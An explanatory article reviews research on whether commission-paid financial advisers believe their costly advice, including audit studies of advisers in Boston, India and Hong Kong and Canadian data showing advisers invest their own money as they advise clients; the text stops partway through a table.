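# Commission-paid financial advisers who believe in the costly advice they give

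## How commission-paid advice works and what it means for an adviser to be sincere

Financial advisers help people decide how to invest their savings. Some charge clients directly, but many others instead earn commission, which they are paid when a client buys or keeps a particular product. The product is usually a mutual fund, which pools many savers' money and invests it in shares and bonds. Economists and regulators have long worried about how commission affects advice, since advisers can earn well from funds that cost clients far more than simple alternatives.

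*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invest their own savings as they tell clients to, in expensive funds. This suggests that they believe their own advice, which complicates the usual suspicion that an adviser knows about the cheaper fund and sells the more expensive one for the money. How much that belief counts in their favour is a question that applies to experts generally, including employees of AI companies when someone offers their personal conduct as proof of honest judgment.

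### Who pays whom

The sale involves the client, the adviser, the dealer firm the adviser works under, and the fund company. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an early draft from the same project, describes the payments among them in Canada.

The client pays the fund company through the expense ratio, the share of the fund's value that the company deducts each year to cover its costs. The company deducts it daily, so the client never gets a bill. The adviser's pay depends on which version of the fund the client buys. With a front-end load fund, the client pays the adviser a fee on the day of purchase, typically 5% at most. They can negotiate the fee and often settle on zero. With a back-end load fund, the client pays nothing that day. Instead, the fund company pays the adviser a sales commission, usually 5% of the purchase. To protect that outlay, it imposes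 a deferred sales charge, a penalty for selling early that shrinks to zero over several years. In both versions, the fund company also pays the adviser a trailing commission each year for as long as the client holds the fund, usually 1% a year for front-end funds and 0.5% for back-end funds.

Take a client who puts $10,000 into a fund with an expense ratio of 2.4%, and suppose the holding stays at $10,000.

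| On a $10,000 holding | Back-end load fund | Front-end load fund, load waived |
|---|---|---|
| Fund company pays the adviser's side at purchase | $500 | $0 |
| Fund company pays the adviser's side each year | $50 | $100 |
| Client pays the fund company each year | $240 | $240 |
| Client's penalty for selling everything in year 1 | $500 | $0 |
| Client's penalty for selling everything in year 7 | $71 | $0 |
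| Adviser's side has received after 7 years | $850 | $700 |

"The adviser's side" means the adviser and the dealer firm together. At the largest Canadian dealers, advisers kept about 78% of commissions in 2010, so the adviser in the back-end case takes home roughly $390 at the sale and $39 a year afterward. The adviser's total earnings from the back-end version stay higher until the tenth year. But once the penalty lapses after year seven, the adviser has a reason to move the client to another fund, because a new back-end fund pays another $500 commission and a front-end fund doubles the trailing commission. The penalties in the table ignore a common concession that lets the client sell a tenth of the holding each year free of charge.

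The fund company recovers the $500 from the $240 a year, though to the client it looks like somebody else's money. The company keeps $190 of the $240 in the back-end version and only $140 in the front-end version. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a no-load version, with no sales commission and no penalty, would often have cost the client less and left them freer to sell. Yet the average client in their data had 64% of assets in back-end funds and 2% in no-load funds. The adviser picks the version, in consultation with the client.

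Canada has since banned new purchases under the back-end option. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) announced that it would join the other Canadian regulators in imposing the ban from June 2022. It said upfront commissions gave dealers an incentive to sell funds with exit penalties. Existing penalty schedules could run to their end, so a client who bought just before the ban may face a penalty until 2029. Dealers that give advice can still receive trailing commissions. Clients have also had trouble seeing what they pay. Annual statements will show fund expenses for the first time under rules that start in January 2027, according to *Total Cost Reporting*, a guide from the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO).

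In the United States, advisers have mostly moved to fees that clients pay directly. Li (2026), in *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025*, reports that 92% of gross sales of long-term mutual funds in 2025 went to funds with no load and no 12b-1 fee, up from 46% in 2000. The 12b-1 fee is the closest US equivalent of a trailing commission.

### Active funds, index funds and the case for the cheap one

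Commissions aside, some funds are more expensive than others mostly because of how their managers invest. An actively managed fund employs managers who pick investments to try to beat the market. An index fund copies a market index such as the S&P 500, which tracks large American companies, so it needs little research or trading. Li reports that the average expense ratio of American share funds in 2025, weighted by the money in each fund, was 0.64% for active funds and 0.05% for index funds.

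Canadian advisers' clients paid much more. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), in a draft of *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that the funds clients bought between 1999 and 2013 had an average expense ratio of 2.36%, about the Canadian norm. Part of the gap from the American figure of 0.64% is the adviser's pay, which the Canadian figure includes and the American one mostly excludes. Index funds held about 1.5% of the Canadian market at the time, although more than half of the hundred largest fund families offered one.

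The theoretical case for index funds is arithmetic. Suppose the share market returns 7% in a year before costs. Index investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, so they earn 7%. All investors together own the whole market, so together they also earn 7%. The remaining investors, who are the active ones, must therefore have earned 7% between them. Active investors pay higher costs, so after costs the average active dollar earns less than the average index dollar by the difference in costs, however skilled the managers are.

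This argument has two gaps. First, "active investors" includes private traders and pension funds as well as mutual funds, so mutual fund managers could in principle win at the others' expense. Second, *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) objects that the market changes as companies issue and buy back shares and index makers revise their lists, so even index investors have to trade. Active managers can profit from those trades, and as a group they can be worth a positive fee. This is a good objection to the claim that active management must lose, but it leaves open whether the funds sold to ordinary savers earn back their fees, which has to be settled with data.

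S&P Dow Jones Indices, which licenses indexes to fund companies and so has a stake in the result, counts twice a year how many funds fall short of an index. Nelesen, Hyman and Flaherty (2026), in *SPIVA Canada Mid-Year 2026*, report that 98.8% of Canadian share funds fell short of the Canadian index over the ten years to June 2026. Edwards, in *SPIVA By the Numbers*, explains that the count includes every fund on sale at the start of the period and treats any that close or merge as failures. Some 44% of the Canadian share funds disappeared over the ten years, but even among the survivors, only about one in fifty beat the index. American stock pickers do a little better in the short run. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 79% of large-company funds fell behind the S&P 500 in 2025 and 67% did in the first half of 2026, when conditions favoured them.

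Index funds charge fees, but an index has no costs, so the research firm Morningstar sets active funds an easier test by comparing them with index funds that savers could actually have bought. Even by this test, InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that only a quarter of American active funds survived and beat their index rivals over the ten years to June 2026. The success rate was 33% among the cheapest fifth of funds and 20% among the most expensive fifth. It also varied by market, from 5% among funds that buy large fast-growing American companies to 45% among bond funds. Morningstar (2026) adds that in a few categories, including emerging markets and core bonds, a saver who picked a cheap active fund at random had better than even odds of success.

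The evidence against expensive funds is therefore firmer than the evidence against active ones, though most finance researchers still find the latter sufficient. Linnainmaa and colleagues, in the 2015 draft, describe a "near consensus" among academics that index funds are the better choice for investors with no special information. Polls of economists also support index funds, but less directly than people sometimes suppose. Chicago Booth's *Five Issues Economists (Mostly) Agreed On in 2013* (2013) describes a poll in which all but one panellist favoured a cheap, diversified index fund, but the alternative was a handful of individual shares rather than an active fund.

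Even a yearly charge of 2% greatly reduces savings over time because its effect compounds. If a saver invests $10,000 for 20 years and the investments return 6% a year before charges, a 0.2% charge leaves growth of 5.8% a year and a final sum of about $30,900. A 2.4% charge leaves growth of 3.6% a year and a final sum of about $20,300. The higher charge reduces the final sum by about a third and the gain by about half. The reduction in the final sum is still close to a third if the assumed return is 4% or 8%.

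That comparison is a little unfair to the adviser, because only the 2.4% also pays for advice. Li says this advice may include setting goals, dividing money between shares and bonds, and reviewing the portfolio from year to year. If the index investor also hired an adviser for a further 1% a year, the final sum would be about $25,500, which is still $5,200 more than the commission-paid client would have.

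Researchers who study advisers use a few more terms for investing well or badly. Alpha is the return above or below what a portfolio's exposure to known market risks would predict. Suppose cash earns 2%, the market earns 8%, and a cautious portfolio moves half as much as the market. The prediction is 2% plus half of the 6-point difference, or 5%. If the portfolio earns exactly 5% before fees, its gross alpha is zero, and after a 2.4% fee its net alpha is minus 2.4%. (Fuller versions of the calculation add other known risks, such as those of small companies or of long-dated bonds.)

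Return chasing means buying funds because they have recently done well. Linnainmaa and colleagues measure it by ranking all funds on their past year's return and noting where an investor's purchases fall; someone who ignored past returns would average around the 50th percentile. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* calls the persistence of outperformance "fleeting", so a good past year is little reason to buy a fund. Underdiversification means holding too narrow a set of investments, which exposes the saver to risk that a broader set would cancel out. In standard theory, investors earn no extra return for bearing that risk.

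### Sincere, disinterested, accurate

When people ask whether an adviser is honest, they may have any of three things in mind.

Advice is *sincere* if the adviser believes it is good for the client, whether or not it is.

A belief is *disinterested* if the person would still hold it had their pay favoured a different answer, or no answer at all. This is hard to establish because it depends on what they would have believed in a situation that never occurred. Even the adviser may not know, since someone who has earned commission on active funds for twenty years cannot easily say what they would think after twenty years on a flat salary.

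A belief is *accurate* if it is true. Here, that means the fund is a good choice for the client, given what anyone could have known on the day of the sale. If a costly fund does well for a decade by luck, that does not make the recommendation accurate.

Advice can be sincere, disinterested or accurate without being either of the other two. For example, an adviser who earns commission on active funds might come to believe, over the years, that they are worth the price for everybody. If the commission had been on index funds, the adviser would have come to believe in those instead. The advice is sincere, but the belief behind it is neither disinterested nor accurate.

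A bank adviser on a fixed salary, having grown up in a country where the stock exchange collapsed, might be certain that no young saver should ever own shares. This belief is disinterested, because no pay scheme caused it and none would change it. It is also wrong for a thirty-year-old saving for retirement. If the adviser recommends a share fund to that thirty-year-old because head office wants such funds sold this month, the advice is not sincere, since the adviser still believes the client should not own shares.

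Finally, suppose a firm pays a bonus for selling index funds. One of its advisers has come to believe that index funds suit most savers, but would believe the opposite at a firm with the opposite bonus. The belief is true, largely by luck. A client is set on buying a famous manager's fund, and the adviser recommends it to keep the account, despite thinking it a poor choice for him. The adviser holds a true belief because of the pay, but gives this client insincere advice.

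### Four explanations of costly advice

If advisers recommend funds that cost clients more than they need to pay, there are at least four possible reasons.

1. **The adviser knows better and sells anyway.** The advice is insincere, and the belief that the adviser keeps quiet about may be perfectly accurate.
2. **The adviser is mistaken, for reasons unrelated to pay.** Plenty of people who invest without any adviser also chase returns and trade too much. An adviser may simply share their errors, in which case the advice is sincere and the belief disinterested, but false.
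3. **Pay has bent the adviser's belief.** The adviser started out with no firm view, or a different one, and drifted towards the view that pays. The advice is sincere, but the belief is not disinterested.
4. **Pay has selected people who already believed.** Somebody who thinks that investing comes down to holding a few index funds has little reason to make a career of selling active ones, and may not last long in it.

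The fourth case does not fit the definitions neatly. An adviser who already believed in active funds before taking the job would believe in them under any pay scheme, so the belief counts as disinterested. But commission pay is the reason the client is meeting a believer rather than a sceptic, so the opinion of the profession as a whole is not disinterested, even though each adviser's belief is.

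Advisers are sincere in three of the four explanations, so showing that they believe what they say rules out only the first, in which they know better. The other three differ in what should happen when pay changes. If a government abolished commission, advisers who knew better should change their recommendations quickly, because nothing would reward the old ones. Advisers who were mistaken for unrelated reasons should carry on as before. If pay had distorted advisers' beliefs, those beliefs might fade over time or become entrenched. If pay had selected people who already held the beliefs, existing advisers would not change, but different people would enter the job over the years.

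Different explanations can apply to different advisers, even within one office. One adviser may cynically sell back-end funds while a colleague buys the same funds for a daughter's education, and a third may never have looked into index funds because the job never required it. Linnainmaa and colleagues, whose work is the main evidence for sincere belief, allow for this in their 2018 draft. Many of the advisers they studied invest as their clients do, but they write that conflicts of interest "may be pivotal" for others.

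## What advisers recommend to undercover clients

Account records show what a client bought, but not whose idea it was. A client who owns an expensive fund may have asked for it by name, and clients who like to gamble may seek out advisers who do too. Researchers avoid both problems with an audit study, in which trained people pose as clients, tell each adviser a prepared story and write down the advice soon after they leave. If researchers assign the stories at random, systematic differences in the advice must come from the stories rather than from how clients and advisers found each other.

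### Mistakes that pay the adviser

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) used this method to test whether advisers correct their clients' mistakes. Between April and August 2008 they sent professional mystery shoppers to advisers in the Boston area. They planned 480 visits and completed 284. Half the shoppers were in their thirties and half in their early fifties. They asked how to invest retirement savings held outside an employer's plan.

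The researchers randomly assigned each shopper one of four portfolios to describe. The return-chasing portfolio held mostly investments that had recently done well. The employer-stock portfolio was heavily invested in the client's own employer, which is risky because the client could lose both job and savings if the company failed. The index portfolio held cheap, well-diversified index funds, roughly what a finance textbook would recommend. The cash portfolio gave the client no strategy to defend.

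These portfolios differ in what the adviser stands to gain. Shares in the client's employer pay the adviser nothing, so an adviser who moves that money into funds earns a commission for correcting a real mistake. The adviser has less to gain from correcting return chasing, because a client who keeps buying last year's winners keeps buying actively managed funds. The index client has made no mistake, but the adviser earns little unless the client gives up the index funds. Cash also earns the adviser nothing, and the adviser could recommend any fund to a client who holds it.

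Advisers pushed active funds in about 50% of visits and encouraged index funds in about 7.5%. They also treated undercover clients who held index funds more harshly than those who chased returns.

| Adviser's response | Index portfolio | Return-chasing portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested changing the strategy | 85.4% | 59.2% |
| Backed further investment in it | 2.4% | 19.4% |

Advisers suggest changes partly because that is their job, and most did suggest that the return chaser change strategy. Even so, clients who already had the portfolio most finance researchers recommend met more resistance than clients who were making a well-known mistake. The 284 visits were split among four portfolios, so the 2.4% must be only a few visits, but the 26-point gap in the top row is too large to be luck.

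Advisers at first responded positively to the index portfolio in 24.4% of visits, more often than to any other portfolio, though most of them then suggested changing it. This may be weak evidence that some of them knew the client was already doing well. But salespeople often open with a compliment, and an adviser who believes in active funds can still admire a client who has saved steadily and spread the risk.

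About 30% of advisers refused to give specific advice until the client transferred money to them, which would have made it hard to collect several opinions before choosing. Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, added that advisers who mentioned fees usually played them down. Advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, were less likely than those registered only as brokers to move clients out of index funds or reinforce mistaken beliefs. But advisers were not randomly assigned to these legal categories, so the duty itself may matter less than the kind of person or pay that tends to go with it.

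The visits also predate part of the American shift away from commission, so repeating the study in Boston today might well produce different results.

### A product with a better substitute

Life insurance agents in India have less room to defend poor recommendations than the Boston advisers, who could say that active funds do sometimes win and that recommending one is at worst a doubtful judgment. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, report on undercover visits to agents who could sell either a poor product or a far better alternative. The work dates from 2010 and 2011, according to *Bad Advice*, a project summary from the poverty research network J-PAL. The Indian research organisation IFMR LEAD counts 229 visits in Ahmedabad and 594 in Chennai.

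Term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set number of years, was the better alternative. Agents preferred to sell whole life and endowment policies, which combine insurance with savings that the company pays back at the end. A 2013 draft of *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar) gives an example from ICICI Prudential, a private insurer. A 35-year-old man can pay 15,140 rupees a year for ten years into a savings policy. Or he can spend 3,409 rupees of that each year on a term policy and put the rest into government savings certificates that pay 8%.

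| Outcome, in rupees | Savings policy | Term policy plus savings certificates |
|---|---|---|
| He survives the ten years and receives | 137,782 | 169,942 |
| He dies during them and his family receives | 200,000 to 216,000 | At least 2,050,000 |

The client is better off with term insurance whether he lives or dies, so economists call the savings policy strictly dominated. He pays 151,400 rupees over the ten years, and if he survives, the savings policy returns less than that. Agents still often dismissed term insurance, saying that a customer who lived would have "wasted" the premiums.

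Agents had a strong reason to prefer the savings policies. At the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation of India (LIC), an endowment policy with 500,000 rupees of cover cost 25,186 rupees a year, and a term policy with the same cover cost 2,767. One Indian bank that sold insurance capped first-year commission at 35% of the premium for savings policies and 25% for term. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees in the first year from the endowment policy and about 690 from the term policy.

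Some people cannot save unless a contract forces them to, and a savings policy penalizes customers who stop paying. Anagol and colleagues took this reason for buying one seriously, although they point out that Indian savers could get similar discipline at better returns from other accounts. In the first two dozen trial visits, the shoppers' script did not rule out this reason, and every agent proposed a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had shoppers say that they wanted insurance against risk and preferred to do any saving at a bank. Even then, agents recommended term insurance in only 9% of the trial visits.

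In the main experiment, the researchers randomly varied the shoppers' stated needs and beliefs. Some shoppers said they wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, a need best met by term insurance. Others said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline, which might justify whole life. Separately, each shopper claimed to have heard that one of the two products was good, so some shoppers' stated beliefs contradicted their needs.

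Agents recommended only term insurance to 5% of the clients who needed it, and only whole life to 74%. They were 12 percentage points more likely to include a term policy when clients said they needed affordable cover, and 10 points more likely when clients merely said they had heard good things about term insurance. Agents thus gave a client's hearsay about as much weight as the client's needs. They did so even when a client who needed help with saving mistakenly wanted term insurance, although correcting the mistake would have earned the agent more. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting a customer puts the sale at risk.

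Agents who did respond to the client mostly added a term policy on top of a savings policy, which makes little sense for someone who only wants cover. Agents also seem to have started from what the client could pay, since they proposed similar yearly premiums for term and whole life policies. Among clients who needed term insurance and had heard good things about it, agents who recommended it proposed an average of 2.3 million rupees of cover for about 31,000 a year. Agents who recommended whole life to the same kind of client proposed less than a quarter of the cover, 522,000 rupees, for about 28,000 a year.

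Two things improved the advice slightly. When shoppers said their information came from a rival agent rather than a friend, it made no difference overall, but agents became about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations to clients who needed it and wrongly favoured whole life. In a separate experiment, agents were also about 10 points more likely to include it when clients showed some knowledge of insurance, though that estimate is less certain. Neither change made agents more willing to recommend term insurance alone to these clients.

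### When agents had to disclose one commission

In July 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, a type of savings policy that invests in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges on these policies, so the only new information for clients was how much of those charges went to the agent. The rule did not apply to other savings policies, including ordinary whole life insurance, which also paid high commissions.

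Anagol and colleagues had shoppers ask agents about unit-linked policies in the weeks before and after July, when agents had to start disclosing their commissions on these policies. Agents recommended them in 80–90% of visits before July, and this fell immediately to roughly 40–65%. They switched to whole life insurance, whose commission they still did not have to disclose, rather than to term insurance. Whether the client asked about commission made no noticeable difference.

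This comparison is weaker than the randomized experiments because the visits after July included more agents who sold LIC policies and took place in different kinds of venue. Adjusting for these differences reduces the estimated fall from 25 percentage points to 19. The fall was clear among agents for government-owned insurers but too uncertain to establish among agents for private insurers. The published article keeps the finding, which shows that a client may gain little from a rule that covers only one of several costly products.

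### Two kinds of firm in one city

In *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2024), Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues used the method in Hong Kong, where shoppers visited all 65 local firms that advised ordinary investors in 2018 and 2019. Only three funds there tracked the broad index, so the researchers tested whether the advice was underdiversified rather than whether advisers recommended a cheap index fund. Advisers recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in single companies, in 38% of visits, and only local securities in 39%.

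Securities firms recommended only individual risky securities in 41% of visits, compared with 25% for financial planners. The difference fits their incentives. Securities firms earn most of their income from trading commissions, which they keep in full. Planners have to pass share orders to a broker and split the commission, and they earn more from products that clients buy and hold. But stockbroking may also attract people who enjoy picking shares, and the job gives them practice at it.

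Securities firms treated men and women much alike, but planners were more likely to give the undiversified advice to women than to men, especially to women who seemed confident, willing to take risks or mainly interested in local investments. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest this is because planners expect women to be less likely to spot bad advice and leave. The Boston advisers also treated women differently, discouraging them from buying active or international funds and encouraging them to keep more of their money readily available.

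### What a shopper can observe

Undercover visits are useful evidence because the adviser thinks the client is genuine, and researchers don't have to rely on what advisers remember or admit. In India, shoppers brought back business cards to prove they had made the visits, and did not know what the researchers expected to find. The researchers also recruited an insurance salesman to receive some of the shoppers and check that they kept to the script.

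Judging the advice requires deciding what good advice would have been. Anagol and colleagues describe a 2011 European Commission exercise in which shoppers made about 1,200 visits in 27 countries. Its organisers judged nearly 60% of the advice unsuitable, but they counted any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky. By that standard, an adviser who recommended a low-cost, diversified index fund would have failed. The Indian figures are more convincing because the better choice follows from arithmetic and depends little on how much risk a client should take.

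Shoppers also see only a first meeting, and they leave without buying anything. The adviser might give better advice once the client has signed up, because a first meeting is partly a sales pitch and the adviser knows little about the client. Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in a draft of *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, find it "hard to imagine" why advice would be systematically worse at the start, but these are two plausible reasons. Still, many clients presumably act on what they hear at that meeting, so poor early advice matters even if it later improves.

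### Would an honest believer have said the same?

Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that advisers often reinforce client mistakes that benefit the advisers. That describes the advice well, but the design of the Boston study is less helpful for determining whether the advisers gave it because it was in their interest. Of two advisers who know the case for index funds, one might put the client first and the other might recommend active funds out of self-interest. A third might also want the best for the client but recommend active funds because they sincerely believe in them and, like many investors, trust recent performance.

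| Client's portfolio | Knows the case for index funds, puts the client first | Knows the case for index funds, wants the commission | Believes in active funds, puts the client first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-chasing | Stop chasing and buy index funds | Keep buying recent winners | Keep buying recent winners |
| Employer's shares | Sell most and buy index funds | Sell most and buy active funds | Sell most and buy active funds |
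| Index funds | Keep them | Switch to active funds | Switch to active funds |
| Cash | Buy index funds | Buy active funds | Buy active funds |

The cynic and the believer give the same advice to all four clients. The Boston results are strong evidence that well-informed advisers who put the client first were uncommon, but nobody could tell from a shopper's notes whether an adviser was a cynic or a believer. An adviser who plays down fees could also be either, because a believer who expects a fund to beat the market by 3% a year will not worry much about a charge of 2%.

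In India, where the better choice was clearer, some agents could still have sold whole life insurance for years in good faith. The official study guide for new agents taught that it was a unique product that no combination of other products could replicate, and agents who learned from the guide may have believed this. Some agents, though, said things that are hard to take as honest advice, such as "You want term: Are you planning on killing yourself?" Another offered a whole life policy and called it term insurance, which could have been a lie or a blunder.

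The 2017 article adds a follow-up survey of agents, which suggests that the poor advice stems from limited product knowledge as well as commission. Upstox's *The missing link in insurance* (2026), based on the Indian brokerage's own survey, reports that 57% of agents admit they do not fully understand the internal rate of return. This is a policy's yearly return after counting every payment in and out, and without it an agent will struggle to compare a savings policy with a bank deposit. The shoppers had learned about life insurance in their training and earned no commission. When the researchers offered the three who stayed to the end of the later experiments a bonus towards a policy of their own, all three chose term insurance, though three people are too few to prove much.

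Other findings are harder to reconcile with honest belief. Some agents in India brought up term insurance when a rival might have mentioned it, so at least those agents knew it could suit the client. In Hong Kong, planners who thought a handful of shares was a sound retirement plan should have recommended it to men as readily as to women. Bhattacharya and colleagues doubt that ignorance explains their results, because every adviser had passed a licensing exam. That is a weak reason, given what Indian agents had to study, and people who pass an exam can still hold mistaken views about investing. The difference in the advice given to men and women is better evidence, because it suggests planners could have given some clients better advice.

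Agents' response to the disclosure rule in India comes closest to showing that they knowingly gave bad advice. Unit-linked policies were no worse for clients in July than in June, so an agent who sincerely thought them the best choice had no reason to stop recommending them. Many agents evidently wanted to avoid discussing their commission. Yet an agent might have sincerely believed that unit-linked and whole life policies would serve the client about equally well, and switched for the selfish reason that whole life was less awkward to sell. The switch is good evidence that something other than the client's needs shaped the recommendation, but it cannot show that the agent knew term insurance was better than both.

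Asking advisers about their motives would not show whether they believe in their advice. Celent's *Driven by Dollars* (2025), a consultancy's survey of hundreds of life insurance agents, reports that agents often deny that pay affects where they place business, although their answers suggest that it does. They could be lying, or they might not have noticed the effect. To find out, a researcher needs to see what advisers choose when they have no client to persuade, such as when they invest their own savings.

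## How advisers invest their own money

Linnainmaa and colleagues compared 3,276 advisers with their 488,263 clients, using records from two Canadian dealer firms for 1999 to 2013. Most advisers at these firms had their own investment accounts, and the firms recorded what both advisers and clients bought. These records can help distinguish advisers who believe in the costly advice they give from those who don't. Both sound the same to an undercover shopper, but only the advisers who don't believe in their advice should want cheaper investments for their own retirement. Melzer, in Tuck School of Business' *Does Financial Advice Cost More Than It Should?*, calls advisers' behaviour with their own money one of the clearest ways to test whether they do what they think is right.

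### The advisers and their accounts

The two dealers looked after $18.9 billion in 2012, about 5% of the money that Canadians held through such firms. Their advisers could recommend any company's mutual funds but could not sell individual shares. Linnainmaa and colleagues describe the advisers as franchisees rather than employees because the dealers paid them no salary but supplied a brand, marketing and office support in return for a share of the commission. Canadian law required advisers to treat clients fairly and recommend suitable investments, but not to put clients' interests first.

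The average adviser had 110 clients, who together had $6.2 million invested, and a personal account of $112,100. A few large practices pull these averages up. Half the advisers had fewer than 64 clients, and half had less than $51,000 of their own money at the dealer. On the dealers' standard customer forms, 83% of advisers rated their own financial knowledge as high, compared with 5% of clients. Advisers were also more likely to report a high tolerance for risk (42%, compared with 12% of clients).

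### Similar portfolios, similar losses

The 2018 draft of the study gives the fullest comparison.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average expense ratio of funds bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of funds bought, by past year's return | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| Yearly turnover in retirement accounts | 31% | 39% |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary accounts | 34% | 52% |
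| Volatility that the world share market does not explain | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Net alpha per year | −3.2% | −3.0% |

Passive funds here include index funds and target-date funds, which shift gradually from shares to bonds as savers approach retirement. Turnover is the value of a year's purchases and sales as a share of the portfolio. In the published article, the expense ratios are 2.35% and 2.44%, a trivial change.

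On almost every measure, advisers did slightly more of what finance researchers warn against. Their net alpha looks a little better than their clients' only because they collected commission on their own purchases. After expense ratios, but before commissions and sales charges, their portfolios did 0.6 percentage points a year worse than their clients'. In the published article, Linnainmaa and colleagues estimate that the gap after all commissions and charges was between −0.10 and +0.16 points a year, depending on which market risks they adjust for, so the two groups did about equally badly.

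An alpha of −3% on the average adviser's account comes to roughly $3,400 a year. Most of that was the 2.4% that fund managers charged in fees. Before fees, neither advisers nor clients had an alpha clearly different from zero, which suggests that the fund managers' investments performed about as well as the market.

These averages are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because index funds had such a small share of the Canadian market that almost anyone who bought mutual funds would have ended up with a portfolio much like the clients'. An adviser who had never thought about the matter could have produced the same figures. The funds were expensive compared with index funds, but not by Canadian standards. Within each type of fund, such as share funds or bond funds, clients' purchases ranked around the 43rd percentile for cost and advisers' around the 46th, both slightly cheaper than the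 median. A better test is whether each adviser's portfolio resembles those of that adviser's own clients more than those of other advisers' clients.

### Each adviser and their own clients

Advisers' own investments resemble their clients', down to the timing of purchases. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 45% chance that at least one of their clients also bought it for the first time that month. When Linnainmaa and colleagues paired the same adviser with another adviser's clients, chosen at random, the chance was never more than 4%. The pattern was similar among advisers with ten clients or fewer, who have fewer opportunities for a match than an adviser with a hundred.

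Advisers' investing habits also predict their clients'. In the published article, the correlations range from 0.12 to 0.31, depending on the habit. For return chasing, the 2018 draft estimates a slope of 0.24. If one adviser's purchases rank 10 percentile points higher on past returns than another's, their clients' purchases differ by about 2.4 points in the same direction. The link is statistically well established but weak enough that many advisers could invest one way and advise another.

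About 80% of the funds that advisers chose for themselves were funds that at least one client was buying or already held. But 72.5% of the funds that clients bought were ones their adviser was not buying and did not already own. This is partly because the average adviser owned only about nine funds, while 110 clients with different ages and goals would need more variety.

Advisers did not keep better funds for themselves. The funds that only clients bought were almost identical in cost and past performance to those that both bought. The funds that only advisers bought ranked 5 percentile points higher on past returns and about 3 points higher on fees, and they carried more risk that a broader portfolio would have cancelled out. If these advisers secretly knew better, one would expect them to buy more sensible funds for themselves.

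### Who leads whom

Advisers and clients might invest alike because clients seek out advisers who share their tastes. A client who favors investments that did well last year may shop around until they find an adviser who favors them too.

Linnainmaa and colleagues first tested how well a client's own circumstances predicted the client's investing habits. Age, income, wealth, risk tolerance, financial knowledge and similar facts explained only 1% of the differences between clients in return chasing. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 16.5%. For expense ratios, the figure rose from 8% to 26%. Clients with more financial knowledge bought funds that were very slightly more expensive than others of the same type, which does not fit the idea that advisers sold the most expensive funds to the most naive clients.

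*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) found much the same for the most basic investment decision, how much to put into shares. This companion study covered four dealers, including these two, with over 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. Advisers responded to what clients told them: the least risk-tolerant clients had 40% of their money in shares and the most tolerant had 80%. But all the clients' recorded characteristics together explained only 12% of the variation, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile of risk-taking to one at the 75th raised the proportion in shares by 20 percentage points. Clients paid 2.5% a year for portfolios with little tailoring, about 1.5 percentage points more than for a fund that adjusts automatically with age.

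This evidence does not rule out that clients and advisers share tastes, since no form records a client's preference for last year's winners. Both studies therefore examined clients who lost their adviser through no choice of their own, because the adviser died, retired or left the industry. In the study of advisers' own accounts, 85% of these clients stayed with the dealer, and 87% of those who stayed went to the same new adviser as the rest of their group. Few of them therefore chose a new adviser to match their own tastes.

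Before the switch, just over 5% of a client's purchases coincided with a purchase of the same fund by their current adviser, and about 1% coincided with one by their future adviser. After the switch, the overlap with the new adviser more than quadrupled, to nearly the earlier overlap with the old one. (The 5% is much lower than the earlier 45% because it counts matches with a single client's purchases, while the 45% counts matches with any client's.) The clients and their tastes were the same, so the new adviser probably caused the change in their purchases.

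Among clients who switched advisers, the adviser's identity explained 20% of the variation in return chasing, compared with 5% for the client's identity. It also explained more of the variation in the use of active funds. But the client's identity explained more of the variation in expense ratios, 57% compared with 34% for the adviser's. This may be partly because cautious clients keep buying bond funds, which cost less, whoever advises them.

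Clients follow their advisers, so they share in their advisers' results. Linnainmaa and colleagues sorted advisers into ten groups by the performance of their personal portfolios and found that clients of the worst group earned 1.7 percentage points a year less than clients of the best. Some of this gap is luck, since an adviser and their clients may all buy a fund that happens to do well. Fees depend less on luck, and the gap in fees was smaller. Clients whose advisers paid the highest fees on their own funds paid 0.26 percentage points a year more than clients whose advisers paid the lowest. Advisers with expensive, undiversified portfolios had, if anything, more clients than other advisers.

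### Could advisers hold these funds for show?

An adviser might buy expensive funds without believing in them, just to be able to tell clients "I have my own money in this." The extra sales alone might make the purchase worthwhile.

Owning the funds could plausibly pay for itself if it helped an adviser win clients. The average adviser's portfolio lost about $3,400 a year. A new client with the average balance of $55,300 who bought back-end load funds would bring the adviser an upfront commission of about $2,150, after the dealer's cut. Two extra clients like that each year would cover the loss.

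Clients could see an adviser's account only if the adviser showed it to them, which makes it less plausible that advisers bought the funds for show. Linnainmaa said on Episode 278 of *Rational Reminder*, a Canadian investing podcast, that this was why he and his colleagues had not expected to find much faking. An adviser willing to deceive clients could also have lied about owning a fund, or bought $500 worth and shown them the statement, without putting a whole retirement account into it. The researchers still ran four tests, each based on a situation in which an adviser putting on a show would behave differently from one who believed in the funds.

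#### After advisers left the industry

More than 400 advisers in the data stopped advising, so they no longer had clients to impress. Nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old dealer.

| | While advising | After leaving |
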